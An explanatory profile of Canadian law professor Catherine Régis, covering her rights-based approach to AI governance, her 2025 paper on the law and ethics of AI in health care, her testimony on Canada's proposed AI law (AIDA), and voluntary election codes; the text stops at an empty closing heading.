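# Catherine Régis on AI governance, health law and Canada's AI safety research program

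## Catherine Régis's career and her approach to AI risk

Catherine Régis is a Canadian law professor who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and voluntary rules that societies use to steer artificial intelligence. She teaches at Université de Montréal, and since December 2024 she has co-directed the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the federal government launched in November 2024. (A separate American body has the same initials.) Her co-director, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, studies the privacy and security of machine learning systems.

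AI safety here means research and practice to understand, detect and reduce the risks of AI systems, including social and legal harms as well as technical failures. Some researchers limit the term to work on the danger that people lose control of very capable machines. Régis came to the subject through work on hospitals, patients and human rights law, and this background influences what she asks governments to do.

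### From health law to AI

Régis has law degrees from Montréal, Sherbrooke and Toronto and a certificate in clinical ethics from the University of Geneva, according to her CIFAR biography. From 2013 to 2024 she held a federally funded Canada Research Chair in health law and policy.

Régis wrote about health care institutions before she turned to technology. *Publications*, the bibliography on that chair's website, includes a 2007 chapter on accountability for how Canada allocates health resources, a 2010 report with Sarah-Maude Massicotte on the independence of complaints commissioners, and a 2015 chapter with Anne Laude on mediation in French and Quebec health care. The first listed works on digital technology are 2015 blog posts with Vincent Gautrais and Antoine Guilmain, including one on whether new tools mean better care. The first on AI is a 2018 article, which she wrote alone, on how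 it would transform health systems. The older titles are about what a patient can do when an institution gets things wrong and who has to answer for it, a concern she kept after her subject changed.

Régis traces her interest in AI to the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a statement of ethical principles for responsible AI that she helped draft. In *Inspiring women in AI*, a 2025 interview with the publisher Taylor & Francis, she called it one of the first comprehensive ethical frameworks on the topic and noted that citizens had worked on it alongside experts, through a consultation method she considers pioneering. The declaration is not binding, and in several later projects she has tried to turn principles of this kind into requirements for organizations.

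From 2021 to 2023 she was the university's associate vice-rector for strategic planning and responsible digital innovation. During those years she co-chaired the Responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative created in 2020 to bring together experts from member countries to work on the responsible use of AI. Mila announced the appointment on 27 January 2022 in *Catherine Régis coprésidera les travaux du Groupe de travail sur l'IA responsable* (2022). Her co-chair was Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of robotics and AI ethics at Sorbonne Université. The group was then working on projects on drug discovery, climate change and harmful content on social networks. Régis said one priority for the year would be to make sure AI development respected human rights.

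Biographies differ on when she held the post. The Taylor & Francis interview lists her term as 2021 to 2023, but the dates she gave Parliament, January 2022 to December 2023, fit the announcements better. She has said the experience made her realize how much AI governance depends on international relations and on science diplomacy, which connects science and diplomacy in policymaking.

Régis received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in AI and human rights in 2023. She holds it at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute in Montréal, where she is an associate academic member. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, brings scholars together across disciplines and is funded by governments, foundations, companies and individuals. McGill University, in *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, describes the chairs as long-term funding, with federal support, for a researcher's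 own program and for training younger researchers.

In January 2024 she took the new post of director of social innovation and international policy at IVADO, a consortium for AI research, training and knowledge transfer that Université de Montréal leads with four other universities. In IVADO's *Catherine Régis appointed to the new position of Director of Social Innovation* (2023), she said she wanted to make the consortium a leader in "operationalizing the principles" of texts such as the Montréal Declaration. CIFAR named her and Papernot co-directors of the CAISI Research Program in December 2024. By 2025 she also held a chair in science diplomacy and the global governance of AI from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funder.

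She still held most of these posts in late 2026. In October, IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l'IA* (2026) listed her IVADO directorship, CIFAR chair and science diplomacy chair, and Mila's *Catherine Régis* listed the co-directorship at the end of that month. The Canada Research Chair, the vice-rectorate and the GPAI post have ended. In November, Vernier's *Une prof de droit au conseil sur la diplomatie de l'IA* (2026) reported her appointment to the AI Diplomacy Council, a group of 15 convened by the Tech Diplomacy Global Institute in Paris. Its tasks include advising governments in multilateral negotiations, and its members include a public policy director from Meta. Régis's two-year term covers 2027 and 2028.

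### Rights as the measure, remedies as the method

Régis set out her approach most compactly in an interview that CIFAR published on the day it announced the co-directorship, by Brooks (2024), *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*. She and Papernot answered some questions alone and others jointly, including the one on what AI safety means. In joint answers that almost anyone in the field could accept, they said that AI is already present in many sectors while still being developed, so it raises problems "at different time horizons", and that unsafe AI would be unsustainable both locally and internationally. They also said they wanted a community of scholars working on technological and "socio-technical" answers, the latter dealing with the people and institutions around a system as well as its code.

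In their separate answers, Papernot and Régis described different approaches to risk. Papernot said his group tests how algorithms perform when someone malicious is trying to break them, which gives a worst-case view of what they can do. Régis said that looking ahead for risks and working out how to reduce them is "a quite instinctive posture" for a legal scholar. The risks she named are possible infringements of human rights, which she works with interdisciplinary teams to identify, analyze and reduce.

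Using human rights to measure harm changes what counts as a failure. An engineer may be satisfied with a system that is right 97% of the time, but a human rights lawyer will see possible discrimination if the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group, however high the overall accuracy. Rights also place duties on others, and in many countries courts can hear complaints. The approach fits some harms less well. A slow loss of public trust in elections has no obvious plaintiff, yet it is close to what Régis worries about most. In the Taylor & Francis interview, she singled out the risks to democratic institutions, including faster disinformation and pornographic deepfakes of women in politics. Her answer to Brooks allows for such harms, since she speaks of legal "or social" risks and gives democratic institutions as the example.

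She also told Brooks that she was interested in "monitoring and remedy mechanisms spanning the entire AI lifecycle", so that if a risk does materialize, people can react and prevent further harm. This goes well beyond testing a product once before release. In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that ranks patients waiting for a specialist. The vendor has tested it on old records and found that it puts urgent cases at the top. Two years later, many of the hospital's patients describe their symptoms through an interpreter, the notes on them are shorter, and the software moves them down the list. The vendor's test was honest, but it does not protect these patients. Monitoring would mean that someone at the hospital regularly compares waiting times across groups of patients and has the authority to switch the ranking off. Remedy would mean finding the people who waited too long, getting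 them seen, and giving them somewhere to complain. This interest in remedy seems to reflect Régis's studies on complaints commissioners and mediation. She did not say in the interview who should do the monitoring or who should pay for it.

A 2026 comparison of Canada and Mexico suggests that rules can achieve very little without working remedies. IVADO commissioned it from the Eon Institute, whose researchers Daniela Rojas and Claudia Del Pozo examined how the two countries deal with non-consensual intimate images made or spread with AI. Mexico has legislation on the subject, the Ley Olimpia, but only 0.5% of complaints about such images there reach the courts. The researchers also reported uneven enforcement between states and a shortage of specialized staff. Régis did not write the study, but when it was released she called for clear rules and institutions able to enforce them, and urged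 "middle powers" such as Canada and Mexico to act together.

In the 2024 interview, Régis gave four reasons why states need to coordinate on AI: to limit market concentration, to define common red lines, to ensure respect for human rights and to reduce the AI divide. A single mid-sized government has little leverage over the handful of firms that sell the same systems in many countries. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross whatever the benefits, and it is much less effective if a developer can move to a country that does not recognize it. The AI divide is the gap between countries that build and profit from AI and countries that mostly receive it or go without. Régis did not name a particular red line or explain how to get a government to join if it would rather keep its advantage.

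According to Mila, her research aims to keep human rights considerations present throughout the AI life cycle, develop rules that help spread the benefits of AI fairly across nations, and create regulatory tools for systems such as health care and justice. Her work on health care has since led to a 2025 paper on law and ethics with Joé T. Martineau. Her work on regulation took her to Parliament over Bill C-27, a federal bill that contained a proposed AI law, and later led to work on a United Nations scientific panel.

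Régis's work on elections is a small example of her preference for acting early. With Christian Gagné of Université Laval and Marc-Antoine Dilhac of Université de Montréal, she directed work on a code of conduct for political parties' use of AI, a joint project of IVADO and CEIMIA, another Montréal AI organization. IVADO (2026) announced on 24 August that four parties in Quebec's National Assembly had endorsed the code, six weeks before a general election. The code calls for transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. A voluntary code can gain endorsements quickly because each party is free to decide how much it has promised, and these parties do not seem to have agreed on what they were endorsing. The Coalition avenir Québec said it had committed to using no AI in the campaign at all, and Québec solidaire described an agreement among all parties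 not to use it, while the Liberals asked that the use of AI in politics be transparent, responsible and secure.

### Where loss of control fits

Compared with all this, the narrower idea of AI safety can look like a different subject. A witness from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped found the study of how to make AI systems' goals reliably match people's, drew this contrast in testimony to the Canadian House of Commons. The witness told MPs that disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and threats to democratic institutions were all real and important, but that the testimony would be about machines smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task.

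Régis has said little in public about loss of control. She does not mention it in the 2024 interview or in her answer to Taylor & Francis about the dangers that concern her. The closest thing to a stated position is the research program's choice of initial priorities. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported from a webinar with both co-directors that the program would focus at first on known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy breaches and discrimination, and leave aside the longer-term risk that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. This was a decision about where to begin with a limited budget, and it is weak evidence that either co-director thinks the longer-term risk is small.

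At the same webinar Régis said, "We need to anticipate and act before [safety problems] arise." She was talking about how unaddressed safety problems would set back the adoption of AI, although her words would also suit a warning about superintelligence. "There will be no adoption if people don't think AI is safe to use," she said. This is a claim about public confidence, and people can trust a dangerous system or distrust a sound one. Her argument therefore gives a government a reason to care about safety but no basis for deciding which dangers to address first.

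Both ideas of safety call for monitoring systems after release, and both can use red lines, but they differ over remedies. Régis's method assumes that after something goes wrong, people will still be able to notice it, stop the system and compensate those it harmed. This is true of a biased waiting list. But if a system has escaped human control, nobody may be able to switch it off, so safety depends entirely on prevention. Catastrophic misuse lies in between. If someone uses AI to help build a weapon and kills thousands of people, there is still a culprit to prosecute and there are families to compensate, but a scheme that works mainly by repairing harm has already failed. For dangers like these, the useful parts of her approach are anticipation and common red lines, which are also the parts she has described in least detail.

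Others have tried to be more specific. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 open letter, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits to what AI systems may do and what people may do with them. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, the signatories warn that meaningful human control will become harder to exert as systems surpass human abilities, and that governments must act before it is too late to intervene.

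Régis's most general statement on AI risk comes from a September 2026 interview about a stage show in which the audience acts as the jury in a trial of AI. She told Augereau (2026), in *Colloque en lumière*, that she hoped people would leave with the idea that AI is "neither a miracle nor an inevitable threat". She said that human choices have shaped the technology, so people can question, limit and steer it. The signatories of the red lines letter would presumably agree that this is true today, but they doubt that it will stay true without early action.

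## The law and ethics of AI in health care

*High-reward, high-risk technologies* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) is for health professionals who increasingly have to use AI tools and mostly have no training in them. Maelenn Corfmat, the first author, is a legal scholar, and Joé T. Martineau works in the management department of HEC Montréal, a business school. With Régis, they reviewed academic literature, laws, ethics charters and official guidelines, without collecting new data, and sorted the most frequently discussed problems into six categories: privacy, individual autonomy, bias, responsibility and liability, evaluation and oversight, and work.

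The authors therefore chose problems that scholars write about often, which may not be the ones that harm the most patients. For this reason, they acknowledge that their six issues are not exhaustive. They also kept the discussion general, with examples from the United States, Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom. A nurse in Quebec could learn from the paper which questions to ask, but she would have to look elsewhere for most of the rules that apply to her.

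### Binding minimums and voluntary ideals

Corfmat and colleagues argue that health professionals often confuse law with ethics. They describe law as a state's general rules for a particular place and time, which courts or police can enforce with punishment. They describe ethics as continuing reflection on values, with principles that people follow voluntarily. Law sets minimum duties and determines whether a person *can* do something, while ethics concerns whether they *should*. For example, a hospital may be legally free to buy a licensed triage tool but still have good reason to wait if its nurses cannot tell when the tool is wrong.

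The authors admit that they concentrated on the basic differences between law and ethics and left out many overlaps. Professional codes of conduct, for example, express a profession's values, but breaching them can also lead to discipline. Régis and M. Laverdière had already published a prototype code of conduct in 2023 for professionals who use AI in health and human relations.

The distinction is useful for privacy. Many privacy laws require an organization to state in advance what it will do with personal data and to use no more than it needs. Developers of deep learning systems often cannot meet either condition, because they feed in large amounts of data before they know which parts will matter. Corfmat and colleagues think that legislators who want AI to spread widely will probably have to revisit or relax these principles. This is a surprisingly large concession from authors who care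 about patients' rights, and they leave open what should replace the old protection.

The authors' clearest example of bias is an algorithm that used past medical costs to estimate how much care people needed. Less money had been spent on black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk. Discrimination law often looks at the effect on the victim and does not require proof of bad intent, which should help victims, but they still have to find out what information the system used and how it weighed it. The authors also worry that doctors who depend on AI could lose some of their skill at diagnosis. They raise the possibility that a patient's right to choose a doctor might one day include a right to an "AI doctor".

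### Consent when nobody can explain the result

Before treating someone, a doctor usually has to obtain free and informed consent. This means explaining the diagnosis, the purpose and nature of the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. It is less clear whether consent to care includes consent to the use of AI in that care, and the answer varies by jurisdiction. In Quebec, according to Corfmat and colleagues, patients have a right to know which professional will carry out the intervention, but not necessarily whether that person used AI to make the diagnosis.

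Even a doctor who wants to tell the patient everything may be unable to, because some machine learning models combine so many inputs in such complicated ways that experts cannot reconstruct why they produced a particular result. A patient who hears only that the software recommends surgery has little basis for questioning the recommendation. Corfmat and colleagues fear that this could bring back medical paternalism, in which the doctor decides and the patient goes along.

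The authors describe a trend in legislation towards requiring organizations to tell people the reasons and main factors behind a decision, but only when it rests exclusively on automated processing. This leaves a large gap in medicine, where a person nearly always approves the decision. If a doctor approves a recommendation after a ten-second glance, the decision is arguably no longer exclusively automated, and the patient may have less right to an explanation than if no doctor had been involved.

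Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, is more optimistic and argues that rigorous validation of a model can help provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. Validation seems to serve this purpose better when a patient is weighing an offer of treatment than when he is contesting a refusal. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and patients have accepted them because trials showed how often they helped and harmed. Similarly, someone deciding whether to have a biopsy may care mainly about how often the software is wrong for people like her. But a patient whom a hospital has turned down for a transplant needs to know the reason, and a low average error rate does not provide it.

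Consent also has to be free, and Corfmat and colleagues doubt that it is when people must hand over their data to get a service, or click a consent button out of habit without reading it. A patient who withdraws consent may have the right to have her data deleted, but once developers have trained a model on it, they may not know whether or how much the data still influences the results.

### Who pays for a wrong recommendation

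Patients injured by an AI error usually seek compensation under ordinary medical liability law. Corfmat and colleagues explain that, in many legal systems, the patient must prove that the doctor was at fault, that the patient suffered harm, and that the fault directly caused the harm. Doctors generally have a duty to make a competent effort, not to guarantee a cure. A judge decides whether a doctor was at fault by asking whether a "reasonably diligent" doctor, working from established science, would have acted the same way in the same circumstances.

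Suppose a man shows his family doctor a mole. The doctor photographs it, AI software rates it as harmless, and the doctor sends him home. Ten months later, another doctor finds a melanoma that has spread.

Harm is the easiest part to prove, although the man will need expert evidence that an earlier diagnosis would have improved his chances. Fault depends on what the doctor could see. If the mole had changed colour and was bleeding, a diligent doctor would have ordered a biopsy whatever the software showed, so the man can win without mentioning AI. If the mole looked ordinary, the doctor will reply that she used an approved tool as instructed, and a judge may well find that she was diligent.

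The man might have a better argument if his skin is dark and the developer trained the software mostly on pictures of light skin. He could then say that the doctor should have known not to rely on it. But he would have to discover that she had used software, find out what it was trained on, and show that she knew or ought to have known about the weakness. If the supplier never disclosed it, his claim against her probably fails. To claim against the supplier, he would have to show how a flaw in the training data led to this particular error, which may be very hard because the model is opaque. The doctor can blame the software, the supplier can point out that the doctor made the final decision, and the man may be left with a serious injury and no compensation.

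Corfmat and colleagues conclude that AI's opacity and the number of people involved make the causal link much harder to prove. This seems to apply more to claims against suppliers than to those against doctors, since a court can often judge a doctor's decision on what was visible in the examination room. Corfmat and colleagues expect judges to require at least that professionals understand their tools well enough, based on what the supplier has told them. When they wrote, they knew of no major court decisions to guide judges on this point.

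In the reverse case, the software flags the mole as suspicious, the doctor thinks it is harmless and overrules the warning, and the melanoma spreads. The causal link is much easier to establish here, because the patient's file contains a written warning, dated ten months before the diagnosis, that would have led to a biopsy if the doctor had followed it. The doctor's best defence is that the tool raises many false alarms. If only five of every hundred moles it flags are cancerous, overruling it can be sensible, but this will be hard to explain to a judge when the patient's mole was one of the five.

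Doctors may find it safer to follow AI software's advice, since a mistake made by following it is easier to defend than one made by going against it. But most doctors still work without such tools, so a doctor who departs from usual practice on the software's advice takes a legal risk if the advice is bad. The balance between these pressures depends on what counts as reasonable practice, which could change quickly.

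Suppliers and hospitals can also face claims. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, an American review, treats liability law as a way to encourage careful deployment, though it can only have that effect if injured patients sometimes win their claims.

### Is the standard of care moving?

Because the test refers to established science as well as doctors' usual practice, new evidence on AI diagnosis could change what a court expects. Microsoft researchers published one such study in the journal Science on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that chooses questions and tests one step at a time and revises its hypotheses as it gets answers.

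*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system gets a summary of two or three sentences and has to ask for everything else. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only the information requested, and it invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests.

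EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 results, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These gaps are large, but a judge would have reason to be cautious. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, whereas hospitals normally send very hard cases to specialists or teams. The study was a simulation and did not measure whether any patient got better. It also compared AI with doctors, while the legal question usually concerns a doctor who has AI available. A clinical trial covered in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that certified diagnostic software saved doctors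 time without making their diagnoses more accurate. A system that performs very well alone can still add little if doctors ignore it when it is right.

The kind of mistake matters too. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covered a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out, so a missing condition can be dangerous even when the model's final diagnosis is usually correct.

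None of this makes a doctor who works without AI negligent today. The emergency results are the hardest to dismiss, though, because the cases are closer to ordinary practice. If studies with real patients confirm them, the standard of care may first change to require doctors to consult such a system when a case is puzzling, as they might now be expected to ask a colleague. A duty to follow the system's advice would need much stronger evidence. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones.

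### Systems that change and apps that escape the rules

Liability deals with harm after it happens. To prevent harm, Corfmat and colleagues want AI systems evaluated before they reach patients. They also want monitoring throughout a system's life, which Régis favoured in her 2024 interview. Regulators have long tested medical devices for safety, effectiveness and quality, but they designed their procedures for products that change little after approval. Developers can update an AI system every few months, and some systems keep learning from new data. Corfmat and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has been adapting its approach for this reason.

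A hypothetical example shows why repeating the original test may not be enough. A program examines scans from 1,000 people with cancer, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and finds 95% of the cancers in each group. After an update, it finds 97% in the majority group and 85% in the minority group. The total rises from 950 to 958, so a regulator who asks only for overall accuracy would approve the change, even though the program now misses 15 cancers in the minority group instead of five.

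One solution is for the regulator to approve a plan of updates in advance, with a minimum performance for each group of patients, and to withdraw any update that falls short. Corfmat and colleagues support continuous assessment by designers and users, and they discuss human supervision at several points in a system's design and use. They leave open how to guarantee these standards in practice.

Other products never reach the regulator. Apps that track sleep, fitness or menstrual cycles often fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, although their mistakes can hurt people. Their makers often publish ethical charters or award themselves quality labels, which users can rarely check. The authors borrow the term "ethics washing" for this practice and call for public authorities to act. Their distinction between voluntary promises and binding rules helps explain the problem, because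 a company that words a promise like a binding rule gets credit for accepting a duty without risking a penalty.

Several governments have tried to close such gaps by regulating AI according to risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four risk levels and bans the most dangerous uses, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have set duties according to a system's impact. But a general law cannot determine whether a tool suits a particular ward. *Implementing good governance strategies for human-centered AI in healthcare* (Da Silva, Denis and Régis, 2024), a chapter in a book that Régis co-edited, argues that health care needs both a normative and a contextual approach. Under the normative approach, regulators are responsible for ensuring that AI is safe enough to use and respects principles such as accountability. Under the contextual approach, developers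 and institutions should find out what people in a real setting need and adapt the system to those needs.

### Training, committees and alerts

The 2025 paper's three proposals are mostly contextual. Corfmat and colleagues want universities to teach health students basic AI and institutions to keep training their staff. They cite a Canadian survey in which more than half of health care students either did not know what AI was or considered it irrelevant to their field. They also want each institution to have an interdisciplinary committee, internal or external, approve AI tools before use. Finally, they want developers to build ethical prompts and ways to report problems into the tools.

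Training is the least controversial of these, but it may do little about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, because it doesn't give doctors more time to check that advice. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reported that human review failed to catch specific AI errors before emergency discharge papers reached patients. If doctors miss mistakes in a document they are supposed to check, a hospital cannot treat their signature as proof that the document is right.

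The proposed alerts are meant to interrupt this habit. A doctor entering symptoms might see a warning that one value is unusual and could strongly affect the result. The authors say that such features should be light enough not to slow people down, but this is hard to achieve. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients in a shift, an alert appears for one in ten, and one alert in fifty reveals a real problem. The doctor will see three alerts a shift and a useful one about every 17 shifts. Most people would start dismissing the alerts well before they saw a useful one.

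*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial which found that exhausted emergency doctors stopped clicking on an accurate AI tool. They would probably be at least as likely to ignore an ethical warning, which may seem less urgent than a diagnosis.

Corfmat and colleagues propose requiring professionals to report problems that arise when they use AI, partly to keep them critical of its advice. These reports would give a hospital information that no test before purchase can provide. But a doctor who reports following a bad recommendation may create evidence against herself, so institutions would probably have to protect honest reports to receive many.

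The committee is the most ambitious proposal. It would include ethicists, AI engineers, health professionals, patients, administrators and a lawyer, and it would judge each tool against criteria set in advance. Knowing the criteria would give developers a reason to work with future users from the design stage. The committee could also ask questions that the man with the melanoma could not, such as whose skin the training pictures showed, while the hospital can still refuse to buy the tool.

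A large teaching hospital could probably fill those committee seats, but a rural clinic may have no AI engineer nearby. In a paper on how health systems vet AI tools, Duke University (2024) proposed simplifying the process and making technical expertise available to under-resourced health systems. An external committee would help, since a region or province could run one for many small institutions. It would know less about each clinic's patients, so the clinic would still need someone to check how the tool performs locally and report back.

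## Binding law, human rights and international institutions

The hospital committees that Régis and her co-authors propose could reject a tool only for their own hospital, while a statute can bind every company that sells one. She argued for such a statute on 5 February 2024, at meeting 108 of the House of Commons industry committee, which was studying Bill C-27. The bill combined a consumer privacy law and a data protection tribunal with AIDA, the proposed AI law that Régis testified about.

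In her opening statement, she said that Canada urgently needed binding rules on AI (openparliament.ca). She recalled that the citizens who helped shape the Montréal Declaration had identified a suitable legal framework as their first need. When MPs asked about voluntary codes, she answered that self-regulation "clearly isn't adequate", since companies can find ways around it (House of Commons, 2024). She liked that AIDA would make companies examine an important system before putting it on the market. She did not expect the bill to fix everything, and she wanted ethical, business and international standards alongside it.

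Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, testified at the same meeting that without mandatory rules, careful companies have to compete with the least careful one. He had signed Ottawa's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, but he told MPs that it was very vague and that nothing guaranteed companies would follow it.

### Two changes to AIDA

AIDA placed its main duties on "high-impact" AI systems, a term the original bill left the government to define later. In amendments it sent to the committee in November 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) listed seven classes of use: employment, access to services, biometric data, content moderation, health care and emergency services, courts, and policing. The health care class left out medical devices because Health Canada already reviews them.

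Régis's first suggested amendment concerned the AI and Data Commissioner, who would enforce these duties. The November amendments allowed the commissioner to audit companies, enter their premises and test their systems, and to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no grounds for one. But the commissioner would still work inside the ministry, and only the minister could order a company to fix or withdraw a system. Régis saw a conflict of interest because the ministry also funds AI. She suggested a fully independent office, with its own money and qualified staff, that could impose penalties, require corrections and receive reports of problems directly from the public.

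Ignacio Cofone, a law professor then at McGill, also favoured independence but described a different division of powers, in which the commissioner would investigate and the tribunal would enforce fines. One advantage of his version is that no single office would both accuse a company and punish it. Régis did not commit to one model, but mentioned ombudsmen and the Competition Bureau as examples to study.

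Her second amendment would have required human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a system may affect people's rights, so that its makers can prevent or remedy harm. The government had agreed to consider human rights when it added or removed a class of high-impact systems, but Régis thought it much less clear that companies would have to do so when they assessed their own products. She wanted the law to require this explicitly, for the rights of groups as well as individuals, and said companies could publish part of each assessment. The Council of Europe, the European Union and UNESCO were working on similar tools, and she proposed sharing expertise with them.

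### How the bill would have treated a hiring program

Suppose a software firm sells a retail chain a program that ranks job applicants. The firm trained the program on past hiring decisions, and the program ranks people lower for long career gaps. Most applicants with such gaps are women who stayed home with young children, and they are as well qualified as the other applicants.

The chain receives 4,000 applications. The program selects 20% of the 3,600 people without a gap for an interview, but only 5% of the 400 people with a gap, which is 20 people. At the 20% rate, 80 of the 400 would have had an interview, so 60 people missed out because of the program. But it rejected 380 people with a gap, and none of them can tell whether she is one of the 60. Cofone used hiring to make the same point to MPs, that bias is easier to see in the treatment of a group than in any one person's case.

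Under the government's proposed amendments to AIDA, the software firm would have had to assess the program's likely adverse effects, take measures against bias, test whether they worked, and include features for human oversight. The retail chain would have had to supervise the program, test its own safeguards, and publish a plain description of how it used the system. A software firm that did its part carefully would probably have noticed the problem with career gaps before selling the program.

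If it did not, the bill would have given the rejected applicants little help. The chain would have had to collect feedback from "users", which could easily mean its recruiters. It would have had to stop the program and report to the commissioner only in cases of serious harm, and the ministry's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm. The commissioner could have audited the firm on reasonable grounds, but someone would first have had to supply those grounds. Even if an audit confirmed the bias, a minister whose department might have helped fund the software would have decided whether to order a correction. The bill did include large fines, with a maximum of $10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaking the main duties, according to the law firm Michalsons.

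With Régis's changes, a rejected applicant could have written to an independent commissioner, who could have fined the firm and ordered it to correct the program, without asking the minister. The firm would have had to consider applicants' privacy as well as discrimination, for instance whether the program was in effect guessing who might become pregnant. If the public part of the assessment included selection rates for different groups, a women's organization could have spotted the gap between 20% and 5%.

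The assessment's obvious weakness is that the company studies itself. A firm selling a product has reason to ask easy questions and publish comfortable answers, so the quality of the assessment depends on the commissioner's checks. The assessment would have added least on discrimination, because AIDA already required companies to look for biased output, and more on rights such as privacy and free expression.

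Neither amendment would have compensated the 60 people who lost an interview, a surprising gap given Régis's interest in remedies. Cofone came closer to filling it in his opening statement, according to the House of Commons record of the meeting. He asked for a system like the European Union's data protection law, in which an agency issues fines and courts can still compensate people for harm.

The retail chain did not build the program and might say that the software firm should be held responsible for it. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by a UN working group, explains how the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights apply to governments and companies that buy and use AI without developing it. Those principles are not binding either, so an applicant could cite them to the chain but could not sue the chain for breaching them.

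### Cost, innovation and timing

Several MPs worried about burdening harmless businesses. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, described a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, and asked whether the rules on general-purpose systems went too far. His example was weak, because a clam sorter falls into none of the seven classes and isn't designed for use in many fields. Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal, had a more serious worry, that law-abiding companies would face red tape while bad actors went unchecked. Brad Vis, a Conservative, doubted that a government that had struggled to pay its own staff could regulate AI at all.

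Régis said that a law can balance innovation and protection by setting stricter requirements as the risk rises. She accepted that mismatches between Canadian and foreign rules could hurt Canadian companies that also sell abroad. She also said that more thought was needed on how AIDA, which was built around impact, would work with the European law, which was built around risk.

The dispute over timing was harder to settle. Perkins said that Parliament takes five to ten years to revisit a law, so mistakes last, and he objected to giving the department a "blank cheque" to write the important rules later. On 14 February, according to openparliament.ca, another witness told the committee that AIDA needed "a complete restart" and that rushing it would deepen people's fears about AI. Bengio thought an imperfect law with adaptable regulations was better than none, especially as enforcement would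 take about two years to begin even if the bill passed. The ministry warned that if the bill failed, AI systems would remain unregulated for many more years.

A law that leaves most of its content to regulations can adapt quickly, as Bengio wanted, but it also gives a ministry a great deal of power with little scrutiny. Régis's independent commissioner would have reduced this problem but not solved it, because the government would still have written the regulations.

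### What became of the bill

Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Evan Solomon, who later became Canada's AI minister, decided to revive its privacy provisions but not its broad AI rules, paNOW reported. The critics who wanted a restart did not get one, and in late 2026 Canada still has no general federal law on AI.

Ottawa has turned to narrower bills instead. In June, The Logic (2026) reported that proposals before Parliament would regulate social media and AI chatbot companies, ban deepfakes in elections and update privacy law. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, quoted an advocate who said the bill's effect would depend heavily on details still to come. Critics had said much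 the same of AIDA.

Bill C-36, the privacy bill, comes closest to helping the rejected job applicants. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) lists fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue and new rights concerning automated decisions. But the bill does not bring back AIDA, which included a duty to look for bias before a sale, and it may not take effect until about 2030. In August, the Parliament of Canada record showed no completed stage since Solomon introduced the bill on 15 June.

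The government also plans a new digital regulator for online safety and privacy, which Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) describes as powerful. A separate regulator sounds like what Régis asked for, but the plan would take work away from the privacy commissioner, who is already independent. Parliament Audit points out that the commissioner would not enforce the new privacy law.

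Her argument about rights still has support in Parliament. The Senate of Canada's human rights committee studied AI between February and May 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the committee concluded that without a human rights perspective, AI's harms may outweigh its benefits, and it listed the lack of meaningful accountability mechanisms among its concerns.

### Voluntary rules for elections

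Régis told MPs that voluntary rules are not enough, but she has helped write some for situations that no statute covers. She worked on *AI in the Ballot Box*, a policy brief on elections, and on the code of conduct that four Quebec parties endorsed in August 2026.

A party that breaks a voluntary code commits no offence unless it also breaks a law. The likely penalty is embarrassment, which can matter a good deal shortly before an election, but only if voters can tell that the party broke the code. If a party that had publicly sworn off AI used a chatbot to translate a leaflet and disclosed this on the leaflet, it would break its own promise but arguably comply with the code, which asks for transparency and responsible use. The proposed federal ban on election deepfakes would deal with one practice much more firmly, but Quebec's own laws govern its provincial elections.

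### Influence abroad

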